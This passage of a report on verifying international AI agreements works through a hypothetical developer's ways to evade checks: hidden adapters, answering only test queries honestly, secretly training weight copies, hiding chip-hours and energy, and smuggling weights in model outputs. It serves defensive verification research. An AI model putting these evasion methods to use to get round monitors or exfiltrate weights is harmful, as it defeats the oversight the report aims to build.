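3. Dunmore keeps the readable data and writes a manifest, which is a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. Dunmore must supply the matching data, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
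5. The data enters a sealed room inside Dunmore's own data center. The room has at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by Dunmore, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
6. The systems then test the result against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list. They compare verdicts and release a minimal answer only if they agree.

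A challenge fails if data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the replay gives a different reply, or the systems in the sealed room give different results, the parties investigate.

The sealed room needs fast AI chips for the replay, but both sides may distrust the available ones. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the inputs but not the reply that Dunmore reported, and using a small, simple computer to compare their output with that reply. A sabotaged chip then can't copy the reported reply, so it has to do the computation correctly to pass.

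This arrangement could detect an adapter in two ways. If the adapter file reaches the servers over a monitored cable, Dunmore has to explain that traffic. But the transfer happens once and is only 320 megabytes, so a random challenge would probably miss it. Replaying replies gives the verifier many more chances, since the adapter affects the computation every time Dunmore uses it.

Cankaya wants the system, which nobody has built, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Even with guards and inspections, Dunmore might send data around the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them.

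### How many replies to check

Suppose one reply in 1,000 comes from weights other than W, and the verifier replays 3,000 replies chosen at random. By the same sampling formula as for training segments, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The total number of replies hardly affects the chance of catching a false one. If Dunmore sends 10 million a day, 3,000 checks cover only 0.03% of them but still have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 false replies.

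| Share of replies from other weights | Chance that 3,000 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

Repeating the audit helps detect lower rates of false replies. If one reply in 10,000 is false, ten daily audits together have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The checks also take little computation. At 1,000 tokens per reply, 3,000 checks take about 6×10^17 operations, or 0.15 seconds on Dunmore's cluster, although exact replay on ordinary processors would be much slower.

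These figures assume that each check recognizes a reply from other weights. If a check detects a subtle adapter only one time in ten, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of catching Dunmore, and the verifier needs about 30,000 to reach 95%. The lack of measurements on adapters matters because no one can choose a sensible number of checks without knowing how often a single check works.

### Cryptographic proofs of a reply

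A proof of inference uses the same cryptography as a training proof to show that a single reply is consistent with a committed model. The verifier has to trust only the mathematics and the translation of the model's computation into equations, not Dunmore's chips. Like training proofs, these proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters.

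Proving every reply would take too much compute for any company, but proving a random sample is feasible. A sample of 3,000 replies would take about 28 GPU-days. Proving time in zkLLM grew roughly with the square root of model size, so if that trend continued, Dunmore's larger model would need about 80 GPU-days, which is 0.8% of Dunmore's cluster for one day.

The newer systems save computation by proving less. In Lim and Yong's system, the company proves a few random chunks of the model and the chunks at the two ends. An accepted proof establishes that those chunks follow the arithmetic of a simplified version of the model, and that the ends match the prompt and the reply. It provides no direct evidence about the other chunks. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and checking took 46 seconds. Three of the five were chosen at random from the 161 chunks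 between the ends, so a single false chunk among those 161 had only a 1.9% chance of being chosen.

An adapter would usually affect many chunks. If it changed the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, about 80 of the 161 candidates would be false. Three random picks would then include at least one false candidate 87.5% of the time, assuming that Dunmore passed off the adapter's computation as W's. However, an honest company that served the original model would often be unable to prove its own replies, because the simplified arithmetic can change the model's output. In Lim and Yong's tests, the simplified model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time.

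Song's system works with the ordinary arithmetic and covers more of the configuration. An accepted proof establishes that the company holds a record of a computation that

- fits the committed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule;
- produced this reply to this request, including any hidden reasoning;
- contains less than a set share of faulty computation and less than a set share of wrongly chosen tokens.

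Both shares are one half by default, so a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering both shares to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even at the default, a full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took over an hour on a consumer GPU. A newer version with fewer samples took 450 seconds on a more powerful GPU.

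Song tested the system against a substituted model, several kinds of compression, skipped layers and a shortened context. Under the final accounting rule, at least 97% of the computation counted as faulty in each case. These changes all save money, but adding an adapter does not, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a company that has paid for the full computation. The system also has to allow for rounding, typically with a margin of 0.4% to 3% of a result, depending on the operation. An adapter whose effects stay within those margins could pass every check.

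The fastest method offers a weaker guarantee. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to all the activations behind a reply. The verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks each activation on it against the certified weights. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues list confirming that a certified model is in use as one purpose of such proofs, and their tests on Llama-2-7B support using the method for this. But the guarantee covers only models that behave substantially differently from the certified one, so it suits detecting a wholesale swap and may not cover an adapter that leaves most replies unchanged.

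### Statistical tests from outside

An outsider who can't place taps or demand proofs can still send questions to Dunmore's public service. The cheapest test, by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the chance the model gave to a token. These numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the tester repeats the question and averages them. The difference between two sets of replies is

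S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens observed and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two sets. To judge whether S is large, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference at least as big.

Hourly testing costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the test reached an AUC of 0.915, versus 0.670 and 0.878 for the older methods. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

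Adapters were the exception. In the only direct measurement of adapters among the four approaches, Chauvin and colleagues found them "challenging to detect for all methods". In one small model, 256 training steps with an adapter moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The adapters came from supervised training on chat data, with a very low learning rate and one example per step. A useful agentic adapter would need more training and would probably be easier to detect, but no one seems to have published a test on one trained by reinforcement learning.

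The test also detects only changes in the service. If the tester compares today's replies with last month's, Dunmore can pass by serving the same wrong model in both months. To check that the service runs W, the verifier has to compare its replies with those from a trusted copy of W, ideally on similar hardware. Even then, new software might cause a difference. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't answer and the others wouldn't give details.

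Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log-probabilities. Researchers continue to develop tests, such as *API-TAIL* (2026), to detect substituted models. But Dunmore could defeat any test that relies on the tester's own questions by recognizing the questions or the account and sending only those requests to W. Taps avoid this problem because they record everyone's traffic before the verifier chooses what to check.

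### Internal use and whitelists

The 95% figure applies only to replies that the verifier could have picked. Suppose W generates all of Dunmore's public replies, while a hidden agent with other weights runs on 100 chips for the company's researchers. None of the public replies come from the other weights, so neither 3,000 checks nor 3 million would detect the agent. Sampling can hold a public service to W without restricting what the company runs internally.

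This gap may not matter under a rule that covers only released models. It matters more under a rule that covers all of a developer's models, because a violation would most likely appear in internal use. A company with an undeclared agent would have good reason to keep it away from customers.

Cankaya proposes a whitelist, an official list of models that a company may run. Cankaya's list of rules that governments might agree on includes reporting AI systems during and after training, with commitments to every checkpoint and to the scaffolding around the model. Each system would then need approval before deployment, "including internal-only deployment". Cankaya suggests a standard set of safety tests as the condition for approval. A tool-only agreement could instead require a verified transcript and a clean lineage.

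The taps would enforce the list, because they record researchers' requests as well as customers', provided that the requests cross a monitored cable. The sealed room can then check whether a sampled reply came from an approved model. Dunmore's hidden agent would be as likely to be caught as a substituted model in the public service, but that chance may still be low. If the agent wrote 100 of 10 million daily replies, 3,000 daily checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one on a given day. The verifier could raise that chance by sampling internal traffic separately and more heavily.

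Internal whitelisting would also interfere with ordinary research. Developers routinely run unfinished checkpoints to check on training, and they couldn't wait weeks for approval of each one. A practical rule might allow any checkpoint with a registered commitment to be run on a fixed set of tests, and require full approval for other work. That exception would need close monitoring, because a company could describe an agent's real work as a test.

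Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act covers internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but that the practical obligations for running them are still undeveloped. Neither a law nor a whitelist helps the verifier sample replies from a data center that has no taps. If Dunmore copied W to such a site and ran an agent there, every check on its declared servers could still pass.

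## Further training on copies of certified weights

The fifth condition is that nobody trained a copy of W further on any of Dunmore's chips. None of the checks described so far can establish this, because they cover only the file W, its history, or the replies of models the verifier can observe. Dunmore can keep a trained copy away from all of these checks.

### The argument from copying

Five premises explain why a certificate for W is no evidence about copies of W.

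1. The certificate contains two claims: Dunmore has a file with a certain hash, and the declared transcript leads to that file.
2. Dunmore can copy W without the verifier noticing.
3. Dunmore has chips on which it can train the copy without the verifier noticing.
4. Training turns the copy into a new model, W⁺, with its own hash. The original file, its hash and its transcript stay as they were.
5. The agreement forbids this training.

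Premises 1 and 4 imply that nothing Dunmore does to the copy can make the certificate false. Together, the premises imply that Dunmore can secretly break the agreement while every claim in the certificate remains true. A more rigorous check of the transcript would not change this, because the argument already assumes the transcript is genuine.

Any remedy therefore has to make one of the premises false.

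| Premise | Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The certificate covers one file | Make Dunmore certify that it trained nothing else | The verifier can't check this claim from the transcript |
| 2. Dunmore can copy W unseen | Custody of the weights | One missed copy is enough to defeat it |
| 3. Dunmore can train unseen | Compute accounting | The verifier must know about all the chips and what they did |
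| 4. Training leaves W unchanged | None | This is how files and hashes work |
| 5. The agreement forbids the training | Restrict only released models | The other parties must tolerate agents in the laboratory |

The first remedy, a signed statement from Dunmore that it ran no other training, is still worth having. If Dunmore hides a run, employees can report the lie and a court can punish it. But the verifier would need custody or compute accounting to check the statement.

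### What could become of the trained copy

Dunmore might use W⁺ only inside the company, for example to write software or run experiments. In that case, the relevant checks are network taps on internal traffic, a whitelist that covers internal models, and compute accounting.

It could also release W⁺ as a new product. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding agent called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch post did not say the agent was built on Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot. An outside developer found the name Kimi K2.5 in an identifier in Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot said a commercial partnership authorized the use, and a Cursor co-founder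 acknowledged that the post should have mentioned Kimi.

Cursor hadn't broken any tool-only agreement, but the case shows how a heavily trained copy can reach customers without its origin being obvious. The outside developer identified the origin from a leftover label, which a company hiding a violation would remove. A more dependable check is to require a transcript and a lineage for every released model. Dunmore would then have to declare the training that produced W⁺ or invent a false history for it.

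The last possibility is that W⁺ generates training data for another model, which is a case for lineage checks. Developers already routinely train branches of one model for this purpose. DeepSeek (2025) reports that, for DeepSeek-V3.2, it fine-tuned specialist models from a single base checkpoint, including some for agentic coding and search, and trained each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used the specialists to produce data for the final model.

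### How much computing developers spend on reinforcement learning

The size of a hidden run matters because large runs are easier to find. Published figures vary enormously.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero, the first large reinforcement learning run, 41,000 for R1 itself, and 5,000 for preparing fine-tuning data. That totals 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip to train the base model, DeepSeek-V3, so the additional training took about 5.3% as many hours.

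Post-training takes a much larger share in later models. DeepSeek gives the post-training budget of DeepSeek-V3.2 as more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Particle.news reports that Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute came from the Kimi base, which means that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 started from the same checkpoint and, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of total compute to Cursor's training. The vendor Digital Applied reports that post-training for the earlier Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base.

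| Model | Training added to the base model | Size relative to the base |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning and data preparation | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training | Over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Over 100% |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 570% |

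These figures aren't strictly comparable. The Composer 2 and 2.5 shares include continued pretraining on code, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a separate phase before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's share is in chip-hours, and chips do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning because generating text uses them inefficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. Their appendix gives a range of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning were a third as efficient as pretraining, DeepSeek-R1's 5.3% of chip-hours would be about 1.8% of operations.

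Useful agents can also be trained with far less compute. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a search agent with 9 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning took 100 steps, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, and ran for 48 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same recipe would take about 17,000 GPU-hours on Dunmore's model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train a research agent, about four days on one machine with eight chips. The agent matched the average score of an earlier system, DR Tulu, after 140 training steps instead of 1,900. The project cost about $1,700, compared with over $30,000 for DR Tulu.

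### The best share and a sufficient share

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers used chess because it let them repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The model played each puzzle move by move, with the opponent replying in between, and earned a reward only if every move was correct. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

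The trend may not continue indefinitely. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

Dunmore has already paid for W, though, and only has to train the copy enough to make a useful agent, so it doesn't need the best share. Over the range that Shen and colleagues studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same amount to a model's score. Cutting a run from 5% of pretraining compute to 0.5% would therefore lose one such increment, not nine-tenths of the benefit. Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning, so a copy of a thoroughly pretrained model like W is especially valuable. These results come from small models, but a 1-billion-parameter language model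 trained on mathematics showed the same effect of longer pretraining.

### Two cases for Dunmore

Suppose Dunmore used 9×10^24 operations for pretraining and either 0.5% or 5% as many for the hidden run. The run's length depends on how efficiently it uses the chips. Dunmore's chips reach 40% of peak speed in pretraining, but 10%, or 10^14 operations per second per chip, is more realistic for reinforcement learning.

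| | 0.5% of pretraining | 5% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.5×10^22 | 4.5×10^23 |
| Chip-hours at 40% of peak speed | 31,250 | 312,500 |
| Chip-hours at 10% of peak speed | 125,000 | 1.25 million |
| Time on all 10,000 chips at 10% | 12.5 hours | 5.2 days |

By the same reasoning, the seven-hour run in the earlier examples would take about 28 hours.

Even the smaller run would give Dunmore 5.6 million rollouts, if each has 10,000 tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 8×10^11 operations per token. At that rate, the smaller run could generate and learn from 56 billion tokens. DeepSeek created 85,000 prompts for its agentic tasks. With that many tasks, Dunmore could attempt each one 66 times.

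Long tasks use up the budget faster. Cursor reports that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, the 0.5% run would allow only about three attempts per task, which leaves little to compare, and the 5% run would allow 33. The 0.5% run could probably produce a competent agent for short tasks, but an agent that works reliably for hours might need the 5% run or more.

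### Low-rank adapters

Training an adapter instead of all the weights saves less computing than its small size suggests. The accounting in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the total into three parts: generating rollouts, updating the model and running any reward model. An adapter leaves the cost of generating rollouts unchanged. For updates, the cost is multiplied by

f = a + (1 − a) × (adapter weights ÷ all weights)

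where a is the fraction of the work that the frozen weights still require. The paper uses a = 0.85. The text still has to pass through the entire model before the training program can work out how to change the adapter.

Dunmore's 320-megabyte adapter contains 160 million weights, or 0.16% of the model, so f is about 0.85. The computation per token falls by 11%, from eight operations per weight to about 7.1. In the smaller case, the run would still take about 4×10^22 operations.

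The larger benefits of training an adapter are in memory, storage and concealment. Dunmore doesn't have to store optimizer data for 100 billion weights or keep a second full model, because the weights in the chips' memory are still exactly W. The run produces a file about 600 times smaller than W. Calculating the resources needed can't show whether an adapter would learn as much as full training. Cursor updated all the weights for Composer 2.

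### Runs this small fall outside existing proposals

Shavit's scheme is meant for large training runs on specialized chips. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm, but excludes small-scale training from the scheme, partly because enforcing rules on all such training would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. If that means at least 2,000 chips for two months, the threshold is about 2.9 million chip-hours. At 10% of peak speed, Dunmore's smaller run uses about 4% of that and the larger one 43%. Real reinforcement learning runs can also fall outside this scope. In an experiment described in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2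 used 512 accelerators and took about 50 minutes per step. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about 35 days.

Both proposals have good reasons for their limits, and neither is presented as a way to catch smaller runs. But Dunmore's chips are in a known data center, so a verifier could apply a lower threshold there without monitoring home computers. MIRI's draft treaty already requires approval for runs above 10^22 operations, which include both of Dunmore's. Detecting an unapproved run of that size is harder than requiring approval for it.

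### Keeping W in custody

The second premise would fail if the verifier could observe every place where W exists. This kind of custody consists of sealed storage, limits on outgoing data, and a log of every time a chip loads the weights.

For sealed storage, Dunmore could encrypt W and share the key with the verifier, so that only approved servers can open the file. The last hundred of Dunmore's 10,000 checkpoints are also worth stealing, because they come from the final six hours of training and any of them would make almost as good a starting point as W. Proof-of-learning requires Dunmore to keep these checkpoints, so the record that supports the first condition also has to be guarded. The verifier would have to begin custody before training ends and include backups.

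Limits on outgoing data are harder to set for a company that sends text to customers all day. An attacker who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words. Rinberg and colleagues designed their check to counter this type of theft. Like the replay of replies, it relies on the shared random seed, and it lets an attacker hide data only in small rounding differences. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they reduced the amount of data that could be hidden to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

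At the same rate, smuggling out Dunmore's 200-gigabyte model would take at least 40 days, but sending an adapter between two sites that both hold W would take about an hour and a half. Rinberg and colleagues were also writing about a company defending itself against thieves. But Dunmore owns the building, and W fits on a memory card, so a check on replies would have to be combined with searches, guards and control of every other connection.

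Shavit's design includes something close to a log of loads. At random moments, software built into each chip records a hash of the model weights the chip is holding, and Dunmore must later supply a transcript that accounts for each hash. The moments are random because Dunmore could otherwise load approved weights just before each recording. Inspectors read the logs on a sample of chips and check those chips for tampering. A chip that had trained all the weights of a copy would hold a hash with no acceptable transcript.

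Detecting small runs requires many inspections. Under Shavit's conservative assumption that chips work at full speed, the 0.5% run would need only 17 H100s for a month. With one recording per chip every ten days on average, Shavit's formula gives about 1,400 inspections a month across Dunmore's 10,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding one of the 17. The 5% run would require about 140 inspections. At realistic speeds, either run would occupy more chips or last longer, so fewer inspections would be enough.

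Training an adapter could evade this log, because the frozen weights in memory would still match the certified W. The software would also have to record the memory that holds the adapter, and Shavit notes that finding where a program keeps its weights is already difficult. Some chips would also have to be exempt, since the same hardware runs climate models and other work unrelated to AI.

Custody can't protect a copy that has already left the guarded site. Dunmore can duplicate that copy without creating a log entry, and deleting W from the site wouldn't affect it. The verifier also can't be sure that no such copy exists, because clean logs cover only the places and times under custody. Custody also offers little protection if Dunmore can download a comparable public model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. But Dunmore can't train any of these models without chips, and even the smaller run needs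 at least about 30,000 chip-hours, or nearly 28,000 with an adapter.

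## Accounting for all of a developer's computing power

Dunmore can copy W without anyone noticing, but it can't copy its chips, and a chip busy with a hidden run can't do other work at the same time. If the verifier knows how many chips Dunmore has and can match all their time to verified, permitted work, no time is left for undeclared training. The negative claim that Dunmore trained nothing else then follows from a finite list of positive claims about how its chips were used. Shavit bases an inspection scheme on this strategy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes its last step as an argument that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

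In a 30-day month, Dunmore's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose its account for the month of the pretraining run looks like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining W | 6,250,000 |
| Fine-tuning W | 1,250 |
| Answering customers | 800,000 |
| Switched off or under repair | 76,750 |
| Unexplained | 72,000 |

The unexplained time is 1% of the total, as if 100 chips had worked all month on something unknown. To see what Dunmore could do with it, let F be the number of operations a hidden run needs, K the number the whole cluster performs per second, and u the unexplained share. The hidden run gets uK operations per second, so it takes

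t = F ÷ (uK)

With K = 4×10^18 and u = 0.01, the smaller of Dunmore's two possible runs (4.5×10^22 operations) takes 13 days, and the larger (4.5×10^23) takes 130 days. These times assume the hidden run uses the chips as efficiently as pretraining does. Running at 10% of peak speed, which is more realistic for reinforcement learning, would take 52 and 520 days. A cautious verifier would plan for the shorter times, because Dunmore might find a more efficient method.

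Dunmore can also stop a run and resume it from a checkpoint, so unexplained time adds up from month to month. The larger run needs at least 312,500 chip-hours. A verifier who approved each month separately because 72,000 unexplained chip-hours are too few for that run would miss one spread over five months.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

Shavit's scheme combines snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips. The snapshots are hashes of weights that chips record at random moments, and Dunmore has to explain each one with a transcript. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot covers only a piece of the weights. Nobody can tell from that piece how long the training lasted, so Dunmore needs a transcript even for a small run.

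The register tracks every chip. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced in 2023, so an international group could count the chips at the factory and record each chip's owners until it is scrapped.

An inspector reads the hashes and compares the chip's serial number with the register. If Dunmore doesn't want inspectors in its building, it can send the chip to a neutral site.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one incriminating hash is enough. Suppose a hidden run uses n of Dunmore's C chips for T days, and each chip records f snapshots per day on average. A randomly chosen chip took part with probability n/C. If it did, the chance that it recorded at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−fT). The chance q that one inspection exposes the run is therefore

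q = (n/C)(1 − e^(−fT))

and the number of inspections needed to expose it with probability p is

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

With one snapshot every ten days, a chip that works on the run for a month has a 95% chance of recording it. At that rate, detecting the smaller run, which uses 17 chips at full theoretical speed, requires about 1,400 inspections a month. Shavit expects one inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so Dunmore alone would occupy about 17 inspectors. Dunmore would gain less than 5%, by Shavit's estimate, from using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors would have more months in which to pick each chip.

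The number of inspections needed grows as the run gets smaller relative to the pool of chips. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere among ten million future chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Dunmore's run is 220 times smaller, so finding it in the same pool would take about 51 million inspections a year, or five for every chip in the world. Random inspection can catch a run this small at one developer, but not worldwide.

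Shavit's guarantee has two gaps. Under a rule with a threshold, snapshots from the early part of a run don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before the limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. The guarantee also leaves out exempt chips, which count toward the unexplained share u unless someone checks them another way. If Dunmore had 100 exempt chips, it would be back to 13 days.

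### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues set out the whole task as four claims that a verifier has to check.

| Claim | What would make it false at Dunmore |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | The transcript of W is invented |
| Declared work follows the rules | The transcript openly includes a forbidden method |
| Known data centers did no undeclared work | Dunmore trains a copy of W in unexplained hours |
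| No hidden data centers or collections of chips exist | Dunmore trains a copy of W in a rented warehouse |

If all four claims are true, every use of the chips complies. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to falsify undetected, so a better check on transcripts won't catch a run in a warehouse. A developer can also combine small violations, such as doing half a run in unexplained hours and half in the warehouse. Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each part, so that two violations too small to notice can't add up to a large one.

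They then describe six layers of evidence. Each is meant to support all four claims by itself, so that using several layers provides backup.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Attackers often break them, and some flaws are permanent |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The most complete taps require redesigned hardware |
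| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical measurements | Estimates of computation are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

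Built-in chip features could leave the smallest margin of error, because they record the computation itself. But in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology, and replacing flawed AI chips could cost more than $100 billion. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest.

Baker and colleagues think only chip features and network taps might detect small-scale use of an advanced model, which is outside the scope of their design. Such use could fall within the margin of error of analog sensors, and too few people would know about it. The same may be true of Dunmore's smaller run.

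### Estimating computation from power

Analog sensors are attractive because they don't depend on Dunmore's chips or software. A verifier can put a sealed meter on a power cable in an existing data center. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use the readings to account for Dunmore's computing power.

The simplest uses the meter only to count the hours in which chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

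explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% and Dunmore's engineers secretly reach 44%. The 26-day pretraining run then finishes about 57 hours early, and Dunmore can use the whole cluster for the rest of the declared time. That is long enough to do the smaller hidden run four times, at 12.5 hours each. If the verifier assumes 44% to be safe and Dunmore really achieves 40%, Dunmore will have about 570,000 unexplained chip-hours even if it is honest.

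The second method estimates the number of operations from the energy used and compares it with the declared work. The third compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce.

Baker and colleagues give no overall error margin for any of them. They report utilization from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They consider analog sensors most suitable where a relatively small undeclared share of computing power would be acceptable.

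A developer can also overstate how much computing power its declared work used. Dunmore might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code padded with pointless calculations that it never performed. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and inspect the code, but Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to detect than duplication.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) quantify the second method by measuring how much energy an NVIDIA A100 chip uses per operation. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference comes from the number format, since 8-bit arithmetic uses far less energy than 32-bit. With 16-bit numbers alone, the energy per operation still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly depending on which numbers the chip multiplied.

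The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. A cheating developer can therefore perform the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. Two limits apply: the hidden work must fit within the spare energy, and it must fit within the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a fraction β of all the operations that the machine could do at peak speed in the declared format:

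β(h) = min[ β_energy(h), (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the fraction of that capacity used for declared work, β_energy is the limit set by spare energy, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's format runs. More declared work lets more hidden work go unnoticed in the energy total but leaves less time for it. The worst case is h = 0.42, where spending the remaining 58% of the time on 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed gives β = 1.16. The power reading therefore can't exclude a hidden workload larger than the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

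Dunmore's pretraining runs at 40% of peak speed, close to the worst case. The bound assumes, in the cheater's favor, that Dunmore could finish the declared work in 42% of the time and that the most efficient versions of everything are possible at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41% of capacity without changing the total energy.

Additional evidence, such as a re-run of the declared work under the same observed conditions, can lower the bound considerably. With the strictest combination of restrictions, it falls to 0.059. If this is roughly the share of Dunmore's chip time that could be hidden, the smaller hidden run would take 2.2 days and the larger one 22. These measurements come from a laboratory test in which the researchers trusted the chip's own energy counter, so they don't include the difficulties of metering a whole data center.

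Power readings seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. A statistical model learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering requests. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. However, if the operator secretly trains during the reference recording, the model learns to treat training as normal and may not flag it later.

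This could work well for a data center that is only allowed to answer customers. But Dunmore is allowed to train, so the verifier would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of generating text, as answering customers does.

Measuring a whole building's power use may make training easier to recognize. Chips training the same model pause together to exchange updates, so their power use rises and falls in step about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that this rhythm grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number, so 100 times as many chips make the rhythm 100 times stronger but the fluctuations only ten times. The paper had to use synthetic data for buildings because companies keep the real measurements secret. Batteries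 could smooth out the rhythm, though a meter on the batteries would then show it.

A verifier could limit what the chips can do together instead of measuring the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to customers but not the updates for a large training run. This would obstruct another pretraining run, but it wouldn't stop Dunmore's smaller hidden run, which a single group could complete in about 41 days at 10% of peak speed.

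### People who know what the chips are doing

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might report a violation, and their evidence wouldn't depend on trusting a meter or a chip.

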